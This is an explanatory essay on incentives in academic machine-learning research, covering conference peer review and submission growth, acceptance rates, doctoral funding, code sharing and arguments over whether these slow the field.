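# Incentives in Academic Machine-Learning Research: Publication Counts, Doctoral Working Conditions and the Sharing of Code and Data

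## How academic machine-learning research is published, staffed and judged

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people build systems by fitting them to data instead of writing every rule by hand. Companies now do much of the work, but universities and public institutes still train most of the field's researchers and publish a large share of its papers. Critics say three features of academic research slow the field down: careers depend on how many papers researchers publish, doctoral students hold insecure and poorly supported posts, and researchers share their code and data incompletely. Others answer that machine learning already moves faster than most sciences and its researchers share more, or that the real shortages are of computing power and money.

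People on both sides of the debate assume that readers know something about the yearly conferences, the unpaid reviewing behind them, and how much an accepted paper counts when its author applies for a job.

### One paper's year

The field's top three annual conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Suppose a doctoral student has an idea in the autumn of 2025 and aims to publish it at NeurIPS 2026. The student typically writes most of the code, runs the experiments and drafts the text. A supervisor, usually a professor, helps choose the problem, finds the money for computing and edits the draft.

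Many authors then post a preprint, a public version that has not yet gone through review, on the free repository arXiv. Other researchers can use the work immediately, and the preprint's date shows who got there first. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) permits preprints under the authors' real names, although its reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's identities. It asks reviewers not to try to find out who the authors are. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that arXiv recently decided to cap individual submissions.

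NeurIPS set 6 May 2026 as the deadline for full papers. The main text could be up to nine pages long, and authors had to attach a checklist covering matters such as reproducibility and ethics. The organisers encouraged authors to upload code and data but did not require it.

Reviewers are mostly other researchers in the field, often doctoral students. They bid for papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign papers using matching software. An area chair, a more senior volunteer, finds reviewers for a batch of papers, runs the discussion, writes a summary judgement of each paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, and a handful of program chairs run the whole process. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs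 and four program chairs for 24,661 papers by 76,159 authors.

Reviewers and area chairs receive no fee. The people who organise NeurIPS are also volunteers, according to its August newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers work either in time their employer pays for or in their own time. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) estimate the reviewing time for NeurIPS 2026 at about 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. The two-hour figure is an unmeasured assumption, and four hours per review would double the total.

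Because volunteers no longer cover the reviewing load, conferences have made reviewing a condition of submitting, a rule known as reciprocal reviewing. ICLR requires more reviewing from authors who submit more papers. NeurIPS withholds the reviews of an author's papers until that author has finished reviewing other people's, and it can reject the papers of reviewers who seriously neglect their duties. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* reports 11 such cases. About a fifth of the submissions to ICLR 2026 still had no author on the reviewing committee, according to the program chairs' explanation of the 2027 submission policies.

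Once the reviews are in, the authors write a rebuttal. At NeurIPS they may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and may report new results, but they can't upload a revised paper. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper, and a second discussion follows that the authors cannot see. These exchanges may achieve little. Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined ICLR's records from 2019 to 2025 and found that most reviewers stayed silent after the rebuttal. Silence is weak evidence on its own, because a reviewer can change a score without replying. But in 2025 the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end the back-and-forth, then kept quiet or criticised the paper in private.

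The area chair and senior area chair make most decisions together, and they consider more than the average score. In 2025 area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, often successfully. They also rejected highly rated papers after finding faults that the reviewers had missed. The chairs write that space at the venue played a negligible role. Once a paper is accepted, its authors get an extra page and must disclose their funding, and at least one of them must present the work in person.

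NeurIPS scheduled its decisions for 24 September, and ICLR's deadline for full papers was 25 September. A student whose paper was rejected by NeurIPS could therefore submit it to ICLR the next day, but only if they had sent ICLR an abstract by 18 September, before the NeurIPS decision was due. ICML takes papers in the winter, and the next NeurIPS deadline follows.

Resubmitting a rejected paper makes sense because the outcome depends partly on which reviewers it gets. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of submissions to two independent committees. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted both times. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance, a paper submitted up to three times would have a 58% chance of acceptance. Real attempts are not independent, since a weak paper stays weak unless its authors improve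 it, but an author who keeps resubmitting clearly has better prospects than a single year's acceptance rate suggests. Resubmission also adds to the reviewing workload, since the same manuscript may need three sets of reviewers.

### Why conferences and not journals

In most sciences, a conference talk previews work that is later published in a journal. Computer science conferences instead review full papers and publish them as finished work, and they are often at least as prestigious as journals, as Kim and colleagues explain. This practice was already established by 1999, when David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman wrote a memo for the Computing Research Association, a North American body of computing departments, so that tenure committees from other disciplines would not mistake a record of conference papers for a weak one.

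Conferences appeal to authors partly because they are fast. NeurIPS 2026 took 20 weeks from deadline to decision, and every author knew the decision date in advance. Conferences also supply an audience. The field has respected journals that accept papers all year round, among them the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), but NeurIPS (2026) now runs a track where journal authors can present their papers to get more visibility. It features 88 journal papers this year, 64 of them from TMLR, while the main track alone accepted 5,290 papers in 2025. The 88 are not the journals' whole output, but their authors still wanted to present at the conference after a journal had accepted their work.

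Fixed dates leave conferences no spare time when something goes wrong in reviewing. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) contrasts ICLR, which needs all its reviews at the same time, with TMLR, which gives each paper its own rolling deadlines. In 2025, some authors asked NeurIPS why they could not respond when an area chair raised a new objection late in the process. The chairs replied that doing this fairly would add weeks to the timetable and derail conference planning.

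### Paying for a doctorate

A doctorate in machine learning takes roughly three to six years, depending on the country, and students normally receive some pay. Who holds power over the work depends largely on where that pay comes from.

In the United States, a student is usually paid through a research assistantship, a teaching assistantship or a fellowship. A research assistantship comes out of the supervisor's grant, so the same money pays for the supervisor's project and the student's living expenses. A fellowship is awarded to the student. The best known, the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, provides three years of stipend within a five-year window, so the student needs other funding for the rest of the degree.

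German doctoral students in computer science are more often employees with a salary and a temporary contract, which gives them the protections of employment law. Under the Academic Fixed-Term Contract Act of 2007, as it stood in 2025, a university may employ someone on such contracts for up to six years before the doctorate.

Supervision looks similar in both countries. One professor typically guides the research, controls access to computing and writes the reference letter on which the next job depends. ICLR's 2027 cap on papers per author illustrates this dependence. The chairs set the cap at 20, though they thought that too generous. They explained that many submitters belong to large groups and don't always control which papers the head of the group expects to co-author, and that a stricter cap at short notice might have put junior people at risk.

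### What an accepted paper is worth

ICLR's chairs list several purposes of peer review. The first is to separate signal from noise, and another is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing. The full impact of research may take years to show, but committees can use publication as a signal in the meantime.

The written rules are more restrained than one might expect. Several of them exist to stop people counting:

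| Country | Decision | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Grants | The National Science Foundation lets an applicant's biographical sketch list at most ten papers or other products |
| Germany | Grants | The German Research Foundation announced in 2010 that a CV could list no more than five publications |
| United Kingdom | University funding | The 2021 national research assessment asked for an average of 2.5 outputs per full-time researcher over seven years, and at most five from any one person |
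| China | Graduation | In 2020 two ministries advised universities against requiring a set number of indexed journal papers for a degree |

Universities had presumably been setting such requirements, or the Chinese advice would have had little point. The advice dealt with journals, whereas machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Many Chinese computing departments use a China Computer Federation list that sorts venues into classes and puts NeurIPS and ICML in the top class.

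In North America, hiring and tenure are guided by advice rather than law. Batya Friedman and Fred Schneider recommended in 2015, for the Computing Research Association, that departments judge a job candidate on the best one or two publications and a tenure candidate on the best three to five. Doctoral programmes there generally publish no minimum number of papers for admission or graduation. A committee with hundreds of files and little time may still look first at the list of accepted papers, because reviewers have already judged them.

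Institutions publicize their paper counts. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, or MCML (2026), announced 110 papers at this year's NeurIPS, 94 of them in the main track. RIKEN AIP (2026), a Japanese institute, announced 43 at ICML and included the conference's acceptance rate. These are press notices rather than hiring rules, but they suggest that directors expect the totals to impress funders and applicants. It is unclear from either the notices or the hiring rules how much one more paper improves a candidate's chances.

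### The growth in submissions

All three conferences have grown enormously. The 2014 figure for NeurIPS comes from Wei and colleagues, the 2020 and 2025 figures from its program chairs, and the 2026 figure from Arbuzov and colleagues, who credit RIKEN AIP. The 2024 totals for NeurIPS and ICLR come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). ICLR's early figures come from *ICLR statistics* by Paper Copilot, a third-party tracker, and its two latest official totals from the conference's own fact sheet (ICLR, 2026).

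| Conference | Earlier years | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 1,678 (2014); 9,467 (2020) | 15,671 | 21,575 | 30,709 | – |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 9,653 | – | 24,661 | – |
| ICLR | 67 (2013); 490 (2017) | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 | about 56,000 (unofficial) |

Published submission totals usually differ slightly because sources count different things. For example, Wei and colleagues give 17,491 submissions for NeurIPS 2024 because they include the datasets and benchmarks track.

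The ICLR 2027 figure of 55,972 submissions needs more caution because it comes from a screenshot of another researcher's table, which Hiemstra (2026) shared on social media. Arbuzov and colleagues, citing a report in *Nature*, write that the total looks set to exceed 60,000. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) gives a firmer count of about 40,500 papers under review, more than double the roughly 18,800 of the year before. The gap between 40,500 and 56,000 may consist of abstracts that never became papers, early withdrawals and desk rejections (rejections by the organisers without a judgement on merit).

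That doubling broke from a long, steep and fairly regular climb. The same analysis fits a constant growth rate of 54% a year to the years 2023 to 2025 and carries it forward. This gives 17,200 papers for 2026, close to the actual number, and 26,400 for 2027. The actual total for 2027 was about 14,000 papers higher, and that excess made up 35% of the year's papers.

### What an acceptance rate means

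An acceptance rate looks like a simple fraction, but people disagree about the bottom half of it. ICLR 2026 shows how much this matters. In its retrospective on that year, ICLR reports 19,525 valid submissions, of which the organisers desk-rejected 779 and the authors withdrew 5,042. Another 13,763 reached a decision, and 5,355 of those were successful. (The parts add up to 59 more than the whole, and the fact sheet gives 5,357 acceptances, so the last digits deserve no great trust.)

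ICLR publishes an acceptance rate of 27.4%, which is the number of accepted papers divided by all submissions. This rate describes the odds for somebody about to submit. Among papers that reached a decision, the rate is 38.9%. That group leaves out many papers with poor reviews, since authors often withdraw them and try elsewhere. A conference could make itself look more selective without changing its standards by attracting more papers with no chance of acceptance. Neither rate gives the share of research that eventually gets published, because the same paper can be counted in the totals of several conferences.

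### What a claim of slowed progress has to establish

A race for publications is holding the field back only if rewards change how researchers behave, that change alters the research they produce, and the altered research slows the field's progress. The growth figures alone do not establish all three.

The growth figures are only weak evidence of how researchers behave. Submissions could triple because each researcher writes three times as much, or because there are three times as many researchers. ICLR's chairs point to both. They describe a field with many more newcomers than experts, and they think competition for jobs pushes even established researchers to produce more papers with AI tools. They add that much of the growth came before those tools were any good. The chairs are well placed to observe the field, but confirming their view would require data on how the same people behave under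 different rewards.

A change in researchers' behaviour also doesn't always change the research. Some authors divide one project into several very similar papers, which the NeurIPS handbook calls "thin slicing". This takes up reviewers' time and gives readers more to get through, but the experiments may be the same ones the authors would have run anyway. Rushing an experiment to meet a deadline, or dropping a risky project for a safe one, changes the research itself. Evidence of thin slicing therefore doesn't show that researchers are rushing their experiments.

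The effect on progress is the hardest to show. A thousand weak papers can do a field great harm if they bury good work or take up the efforts of people who would have done it, but they do no harm if the field's members ignore them. Measuring the effect also requires a comparison, which could be a world with fewer papers, different papers, or the same papers and better reviewing. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which models the interplay of AI-assisted research and peer review, acknowledges that the parts of its feedback loop have unequal support and that ICLR's counts do not show that automation caused the growth. Similar caution applies to other arguments with several steps, because the doubts compound. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument has only about a 51% chance.

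"Progress" can also mean different things. It can mean better systems, such as models that score higher on a test, cost less to run or do something no earlier model could. It can mean reliable knowledge, which still holds when other people check it. Or it can mean new ideas, including methods and questions that later researchers take up. ICLR's chairs ask reviewers to judge correctness and significance, which correspond roughly to reliable knowledge and new ideas. They call correctness mostly objective, though often very laborious to verify, and significance entirely subjective.

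Better systems, reliable knowledge and new ideas don't always advance together. Engineers can improve a system by trial and error without anyone learning why it works. A careful study showing that a popular method fails outside its original test adds to reliable knowledge without immediately improving any system. New ideas can look like failures for a long time, as neural networks did to much of the field before 2012. Critics who cite results that nobody can reproduce and defenders who cite rapidly improving models may therefore both have their facts right, and a study that measures only one kind of progress cannot settle their disagreement.

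## The case that present incentives slow research

Critics mostly complain that the field produces too little reliable knowledge and too few new ideas, though they rarely deny that machine-learning systems have improved quickly. They think the same people, with the same money and computers, would learn more if careers rewarded different work.

### Papers written to satisfy reviewers

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made the best-known version of this complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), written for an ICML debate workshop. They describe four bad habits they suspected were spreading. They took many of their examples from their own papers and from well-known laboratories to avoid harming students, who couldn't easily respond to criticism.

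Researchers have a habit of presenting guesses as explanations. The inventors of batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training, wrote that it works by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. They never specified how to measure this shift, and later work suggested that the explanation might be wrong. Other researchers nevertheless repeated it as a well-known fact.

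Authors also often fail to identify which part of a new method improved its results. Researchers usually check this with an ablation study, removing one component at a time and measuring performance again. Without one, they may recommend five changes when only one helps. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a group who re-examined a series of supposedly better language models and traced the gains to more careful tuning of hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. When the group tuned every model equally, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

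Lipton and Steinhardt use "mathiness" to mean mathematics that impresses readers without helping them. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, includes a theorem about a simpler class of problems than the paper addresses, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations. The colleague didn't approve of this but knew what reviewers found convincing.

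The fourth habit is using grand words for modest results. "Reading comprehension" was once a distant goal of artificial intelligence but came to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. Researchers who examined one such dataset, built from news articles, found that simple models beat the elaborate ones.

All this could slow research by misdirecting researchers. A student who wrongly believes that all five changes matter will rebuild all five, and one who wrongly thinks a problem is solved will work on something else.

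Lipton and Steinhardt speculate about the causes, mentioning publication counts only in passing. They suggest that strong results make authors and reviewers more forgiving of a paper's weaknesses. The field has grown so fast that many reviewers are inexperienced, while experienced reviewers are so busy that they rely on a mental checklist, which favours formulaic papers over ambitious ones. A reviewer who spots a flaw may accept the paper anyway, since the authors could submit it unchanged elsewhere. Authors also have reasons to seek attention from journalists and from investors, who sometimes fund a company because of a single paper.

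In *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning*, a report on a workshop at NeurIPS 2019, Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues (2020) write that the number of accepted papers determines whether professors get tenure, when students graduate and what jobs they can get. A student under that pressure has little reason to run an ablation study that reviewers don't ask for. The workshop's organisers had invited researchers to write retrospectives explaining what they now think of an old paper, but participants worried that admitting mistakes would hurt junior people's careers.

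Lipton and Steinhardt give well-chosen examples, but they didn't count how often the habits occur or show that the habits had become more common. They also concede that speed has benefits. The 2012 paper that showed how well neural networks could recognise images combined several techniques without ablations, and some of the techniques proved unnecessary. In their view, though, the experiments needed so much computation, and the result was so important, that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. But they argue that many papers need only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing, and that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful empirical studies.

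### Two months to the next deadline

In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* (2020), Yoshua Bengio blames frequent conference deadlines for rushed work. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who was then on the ICLR board and the NeurIPS advisory board, counted a deadline roughly every two months, including conferences on computer vision and language processing. He argues that rushed authors don't check their papers properly and often move on without fixing them once a conference accepts them. Students sometimes came to him two months before a deadline to ask for an idea they could finish in time.

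The students' request for two-month ideas may be the most worrying part, because a student who looks for such ideas never starts a project that needs a year. If deadlines only made authors hurry at the end, the harm would be limited to more bugs and clumsier papers.

Bengio proposes that authors submit papers whenever they are ready to a journal that reviews quickly, perhaps the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The journal's reviewers would ask for revisions and score the revised papers. Conference committees would then choose presentations from the accepted papers, including papers from a year or two earlier whose importance had only recently become clear. Conferences once helped researchers spread results quickly, but arXiv does that better. Authors who can submit at any time have less reason to send in unfinished work, and editors could look for reviewers all year instead of competing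 for the same people in the same weeks.

Computational linguists already do something similar. Sodhani and colleagues point out that researchers with a paper accepted by the journal TACL can present it at the field's main conferences. But participants in the 2019 workshop doubted that machine-learning researchers would agree to a general move to journals, because many expect journals to slow them down.

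Bengio links the plan to Slow Science, a movement whose supporters want researchers to follow their curiosity without publication targets. Linara Adilova, in *Slow Science* (2021), makes the same case for machine learning on the website of the Lamarr Institute, a German research centre. Adilova cites Peter Higgs, the physicist who gave the Higgs boson its name, who said in 2013 that no university would hire him today because he wouldn't seem productive enough. Higgs is a striking example but a selected one, since physicists who had time to work undisturbed and discovered nothing are rarely quoted. Adilova also writes that doctoral students must now publish at least 50% more papers to get a degree than they did before the 1990s. Bengio had given the same percentage, but as an impression of how many papers students end up with rather than how many they need for a degree.

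The journal plan removes the deadlines but not the reward for publishing many papers. If hiring committees kept counting publications, an author could submit thin papers to the journal all year.

### Projecting the growth to 2030

In *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) try to measure the strain. They took paper counts for 2015 to 2024 from CSRankings, a public database of what computer-science professors publish at leading conferences. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the yearly totals (a log-linear regression), which assumes that the number of papers grows by the same percentage every year. Extending the line takes AI from 21,400 papers in 2024 to more than 65,000 in 2030, or growth of about 20% a year. The line fits closely (R² = 0.979, where 1 would be perfect), but so would a line through almost any ten years of steady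 growth, and a close fit doesn't guarantee that the growth will continue.

They also calculate that output per professor doubled in a decade to more than 4.5 papers a year, and project more than six by 2030. A professor's count rises when the group takes on more students, even if each student writes at the same pace, so the doubling is weak evidence that individuals are working faster.

The measure can also be distorted by professors who publish in several areas, because Chen and colleagues divide each of them equally among those areas. If a professor who writes four AI papers a year adds one on computer networks, the professor counts as half a person in AI, and the AI output per head rises from four papers to eight with no additional AI papers. Someone from another field who writes one AI paper pulls the average down, so the net error is hard to guess.

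To gauge morale, the researchers collected 405 threads from Reddit's machine-learning forum and scored them with VADER, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms. It classed 71% of the threads as negative. About 35% of the negative threads, or about a quarter of all threads, contained words such as "anxiety" or "burnout", although the paper's abstract applies the 35% to the whole discussion. People probably post most when reviews and decisions come out, and VADER may class even a calm discussion of rejections as negative. Without threads from another field or an earlier decade for comparison, it's unclear how much of the unhappiness comes from the conferences' growth.

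Some of their other points have little to do with the pace of research. Flights to NeurIPS 2024 produced an estimated 8,254 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is a reason to travel less. They also argue that much research is out of date when authors present it, because the abilities of AI agents double about every seven months and a conference cycle takes about as long. But a theorem or a careful measurement remains valid when agents improve.

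Chen and colleagues propose replacing the big conferences with a single worldwide reviewing system that runs all year, regional meetings of 500 to 1,500 people, and an online platform to connect them. They reject caps on submissions because caps leave the pressure to publish intact and may hurt junior researchers, who still need to build a record. The objection about pressure to publish also applies to their own plan, since universities could still count the papers the worldwide system accepts.

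### Why a doctoral student might choose the safe project

Critics argue that doctoral conditions discourage students from taking risks in their research. A student's funding lasts a few years, one supervisor controls most of what the student needs, and employers want to see papers before the funding runs out. According to Sodhani and colleagues, doctoral programmes often expect applicants to have published already, so the pressure to publish may begin even before the degree.

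An invented example shows how this could change a student's choice. Suppose a safe project takes six months and has an 80% chance of producing an ordinary paper, while a risky project takes two years and has a 25% chance of producing a result worth 20 ordinary papers to the field. Over two years, safe projects yield an average of 3.2 papers and the risky project yields the equivalent of five, so the risky project is better for the field. But the student who takes it on has a 75% chance of ending up with nothing, compared with about 0.2% for a student who does four safe projects. After a failed risky project, a student with six years of guaranteed pay would have four years left to recover, while a student with three years would have one.

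A supervisor can take more risks than a student, because ten students on independent risky projects give a 94% chance of at least one success. Dependence on a supervisor therefore doesn't by itself make students cautious, and a bold supervisor might push them into risks they would rather avoid. The critics' argument holds only if supervisors are short of papers themselves, perhaps because a grant is up for renewal. A student who objects must then find other funding, other computers and another reference. Busy supervisors may also teach less. Sodhani and colleagues note that several leading professors each had more than 80 papers in 2019, or about one every four and a half days. They warn that students who have to learn the purpose of research from peers, reviews and published papers may draw the superficial lesson that a paper must beat the best previous score.

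*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) uses a mathematical model of science in general to show why it is difficult for committees to reward risk directly. Committees see what researchers discover but can't see how hard they worked. A researcher with no results may have taken a risk or may have done very little. Treating failure generously would therefore also reward idleness, while rewarding only results leads researchers to choose safe projects that prove they have been working. The model assumes that all scientists are alike, that each attempts one project and that risky projects take no more effort than safe ones.

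The model is also awkward for the critics, because its scientists prefer the cautious system. Rewards large enough to draw them into risky work would make their livelihoods too uncertain.

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied biomedical chemistry and found that risky work didn't, on average, attract enough extra citations to justify the risk. They suggest giving researchers early job security that doesn't depend on their output, as Bell Labs did. Gross and Bergstrom's reasoning suggests that such security also weakens one reason to work hard. How much it would reduce effort among doctoral students, many of whom presumably chose research because they like it, is an empirical question.

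Caution could also spread without anyone choosing it. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) models research groups as academic lineages. The head of a cautious group can teach students a method that keeps working, whereas a successful gamble may be hard to repeat. Cautious groups can therefore leave more successful academic descendants, even when successful gambles bring large rewards.

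The job market, like paper counts and stipends, influences a student's choice of topic. Cho (2024), in *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS’24*, describes students who began their doctorates when companies offered high pay and research freedom to almost anyone with a background in neural networks. By the time they were finishing, companies mostly wanted people to work on products built from large language models, and bachelor's and master's graduates could do much of that work. A student who follows this market will avoid topics unrelated to those products, even with a secure stipend.

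### Who pays when an author releases code

The argument about code and data is that authors do the work of sharing them while other researchers get most of the benefit. Suppose an author spends 40 hours tidying and documenting a program, and ten other groups each save 20 hours by using it. The field gains 160 hours overall, but the author loses 40 unless the users give something back, such as citations. Economists call this a free-rider problem. People can benefit from something without contributing to it, so too few people provide it.

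Stodden (2010), in *The Scientific Method in Practice*, surveyed people at American universities who had registered for NeurIPS, and 134 of 593 replied. When asked what discouraged them from sharing code, 78% cited the time needed to clean it up and document it, 52% questions from users, and 45% the possibility that others would use it without citing them. Fewer worried about helping competitors (32%) or losing future papers (31%). One respondent wrote that clean-up outweighed everything else so heavily that the answer belonged on a logarithmic scale.

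Their reasons for sharing fit the free-rider explanation less well. The most common reason was to encourage scientific progress, at 91%, and 87% wanted to be good members of the community. Respondents may have given flattering answers, and people who care about sharing were probably more likely to reply. But 85% also admitted to wanting publicity. If most researchers already want to share, reducing the work involved might help more than offering prizes. Coding tools have probably reduced that work considerably since 2010.

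Releasing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Another respondent had written nearly a hundred carefully documented tools and complained that students preferred to write their own.

### Why people keep to a system they dislike

Bengio's group published mostly at the conferences he wanted to change. A small game-theory example with assumed numbers shows how this can be reasonable.

In a simple model, two laboratories compete for jobs and grants worth 12 points, which committees divide in proportion to the number of papers each laboratory publishes. Each laboratory can publish two or four papers a year. Publishing four reduces its score by one point because of rushed work and lost evenings.

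| | B publishes two | B publishes four |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes two** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 4, B gets 7 |
| **A publishes four** | A gets 7, B gets 4 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If A and B publish two papers each, they get six points each. If only A moves to four, it has four of the six papers and gets eight points, minus the one it spent, which leaves seven. If both publish four, they split the 12 points evenly again, but each has spent a point and is left with five. Whether B publishes two or four, A is one point better off publishing four, and the same is true for B. Both therefore publish four, although both would prefer the six points they would get by publishing two each.

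The trap depends on three assumptions. The first is that the pool is fixed, so one laboratory's gain comes out of the other's share. If the extra papers attracted new money and raised the pool to 16 points, each laboratory would end up with seven and neither would have reason to complain. The second is that committees count papers. If they read only the best two from each laboratory, a laboratory that wrote extra papers would lose a point and gain nothing. The third is that the extra papers use up only one point. If a fee or a reviewing duty raised that above two points, writing two papers would be the better choice.

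The laboratories could also avoid overpublishing by agreeing on a limit, provided someone enforced it. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026), a paper on software-engineering research, mentions Brian Randell's proposal to give every researcher a lifetime ration of research articles. Facing the same choice every year might help too. If each laboratory threatens to publish four papers every year once the other does, both do better by holding back, as long as they care about next year at least half as much as this one. A student who is about to leave may not care that much, and in a large field nobody would notice who broke the agreement.

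A large field also makes cheating more attractive. With 100 laboratories and a pool of 600 points, a laboratory that alone increases its output from two papers to four gains nearly six points before costs, compared with two points in the two-laboratory game.

The table omits the effects on everyone else. If the extra papers are useful, other researchers may gain more than the two laboratories lose, in which case the race speeds up research even though both laboratories dislike it. If the papers are poor, they also burden other people. *Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process* (Sculley, Snoek and Wiltschko, 2019) compares reviewers' time to a common pasture that everyone overgrazes. In 2018, NeurIPS received 1,366 submissions with an average score of four or below, and these took more than 4,000 reviews even though they had almost no chance of acceptance. The submitters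 paid nothing for the reviews. The paper proposes paying reviewers $1,000 for each good review.

According to *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, university rankings shape promotion rules, which lead professors to write more papers, and busy professors have less time to judge quality, so employers count papers too. The Computing Research Association advised judging people on a few papers, but this addressed only part of the loop and has not stopped it.

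*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* models a different trap, in which a community can settle into either good habits or bad ones. Authors choose between exploratory work and work designed for acceptance, and reviewers choose between checking carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality. Suppose authors do better by exploring as long as fewer than 40% of reviews are superficial, and reviewers do better by checking carefully as long as fewer than 60% of authors chase acceptance. When both shares are below these thresholds, good habits reinforce each other. When both are above, an author who explores gets little credit and a reviewer who checks carefully can't keep up, so neither has a reason to change first. The model shows that such a trap is possible, but its numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real conference.

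The system could persist even if nobody made such a calculation. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) sets out an argument called the natural selection of bad science. In this argument, groups with long publication lists win funding and train the next generation, so the habits that produce long lists spread. The argument assumes that researchers publish more over time and can do so only by putting less into each paper.

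### What the critics should expect to find

Each argument makes predictions that researchers could check, ideally by comparing similar people under different rules.

| Suspected cause | What researchers should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for paper counts | The same people write weaker papers when employers reward numbers more heavily | Quality holds up, or counts rise only because more people sign each paper |
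| Frequent deadlines | Papers finished just before a deadline contain more errors than similar papers with flexible dates | Papers in journals without deadlines contain just as many |
| Insecure doctoral posts | Students who receive longer funding through a lottery or rule change take on riskier projects | They choose the same projects, or simply follow the job market |
| The cost of sharing | More authors release code when release takes less work or brings more credit | Authors hold back even when release is easy and brings credit |

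If there is a trap, we should expect many researchers to say that they would publish less if everyone else did, but not on their own. A temporary cap on submissions would help show which kind of trap it is. In the two-laboratory game, output rises again as soon as the cap ends, whereas in the model of authors and reviewers, a long enough cap could change habits permanently.

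## The case that these incentives are not the main obstacle

Some researchers think machine learning works well as it is, because results spread within days and thousands of groups test ideas that are cheap to try. Others accept many of the complaints about publishing but think that universities' main problem is a lack of computing power and money, and that companies hire away many of the people who could use them. The two positions are independent, and a person could hold both.

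### Many small bets

The argument for frequent small papers is that improvements build on one another. Suppose each new method raises the best score by 3%, and nobody can start on the next method before reading about the last. Six rounds a year would raise the score by about 19%, compared with about 6% for two rounds. A group that spends four months polishing a paper before sharing its finding delays everyone who would have built on it.

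Small projects also let the field spread its money widely. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 first authors of papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that researchers adapt to many tasks. The median project took 123 days and had four contributors. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, the graphics chips used to train most models. A university can afford many projects of that size, even if most fail.

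Critics could cite the same 123 days as evidence for their own side, since they worry that deadlines crowd out longer projects.

Small improvements also add up to less than the 3% example suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the computing saved by several well-known improvements to language models. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain, probably because some of them fix the same weakness.

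### Donoho's three conditions

The Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, offers a fuller explanation of the field's speed. He credits three practices and thinks a field needs all of them at once:

1. Researchers share their data, so that anyone can load it with a line of code.
2. They share their code in a form that lets another team rerun the whole experiment. Posting a program isn't enough, because the other team also needs the same surrounding software and the same sequence of steps.
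3. They compete in open challenges. Everyone works on the same public dataset, a fixed formula scores each entry, and a public leaderboard ranks the results.

Donoho shows what goes wrong when one practice is missing. Competitors in the million-dollar Netflix contest, which ended in 2009, had common data and a common score but didn't generally share code, so they couldn't build on each other's programs. In much clinical research, hospitals keep patient records private, so outsiders who read about a method can't run it on the same data. When researchers share data and code without a challenge, there is no agreed task, so others have little reason to rerun their work. Donoho had expected data and code sharing to spread, but the power of challenges surprised him.

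With all three in place, a researcher can hear about a result, rerun it within minutes, change something and post a better score, which prompts others to do the same. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility. He describes the field's papers as "highly stereotyped press releases" for the data and code that come with them. If he is right, a thin paper does little harm, because its readers mostly want the data and code.

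He even thinks these practices mattered more than deep learning. Challenges had already improved face, fingerprint and speech recognition for decades, and he expects other methods would have improved in much the same way if companies had invested as heavily in them.

Other fields have much more friction than machine learning. According to *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), a large check of published work in psychology and cognitive science found that 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows could be reproduced. But this doesn't establish that friction is why those fields move more slowly, because machine learning also had billions of dollars from companies and an increase in computing power that Donoho puts at perhaps 10,000-fold worldwide since smartphones arrived.

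One of Donoho's own examples shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Since 1994, researchers have competed in CASP, a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Donoho writes that CASP followed all three practices rigorously and that predictions improved gradually. Then DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered with what he calls "overwhelming computational resources" and won. The open contest gave DeepMind a target and a way to prove its success, but two decades of openness hadn't produced such a large improvement.

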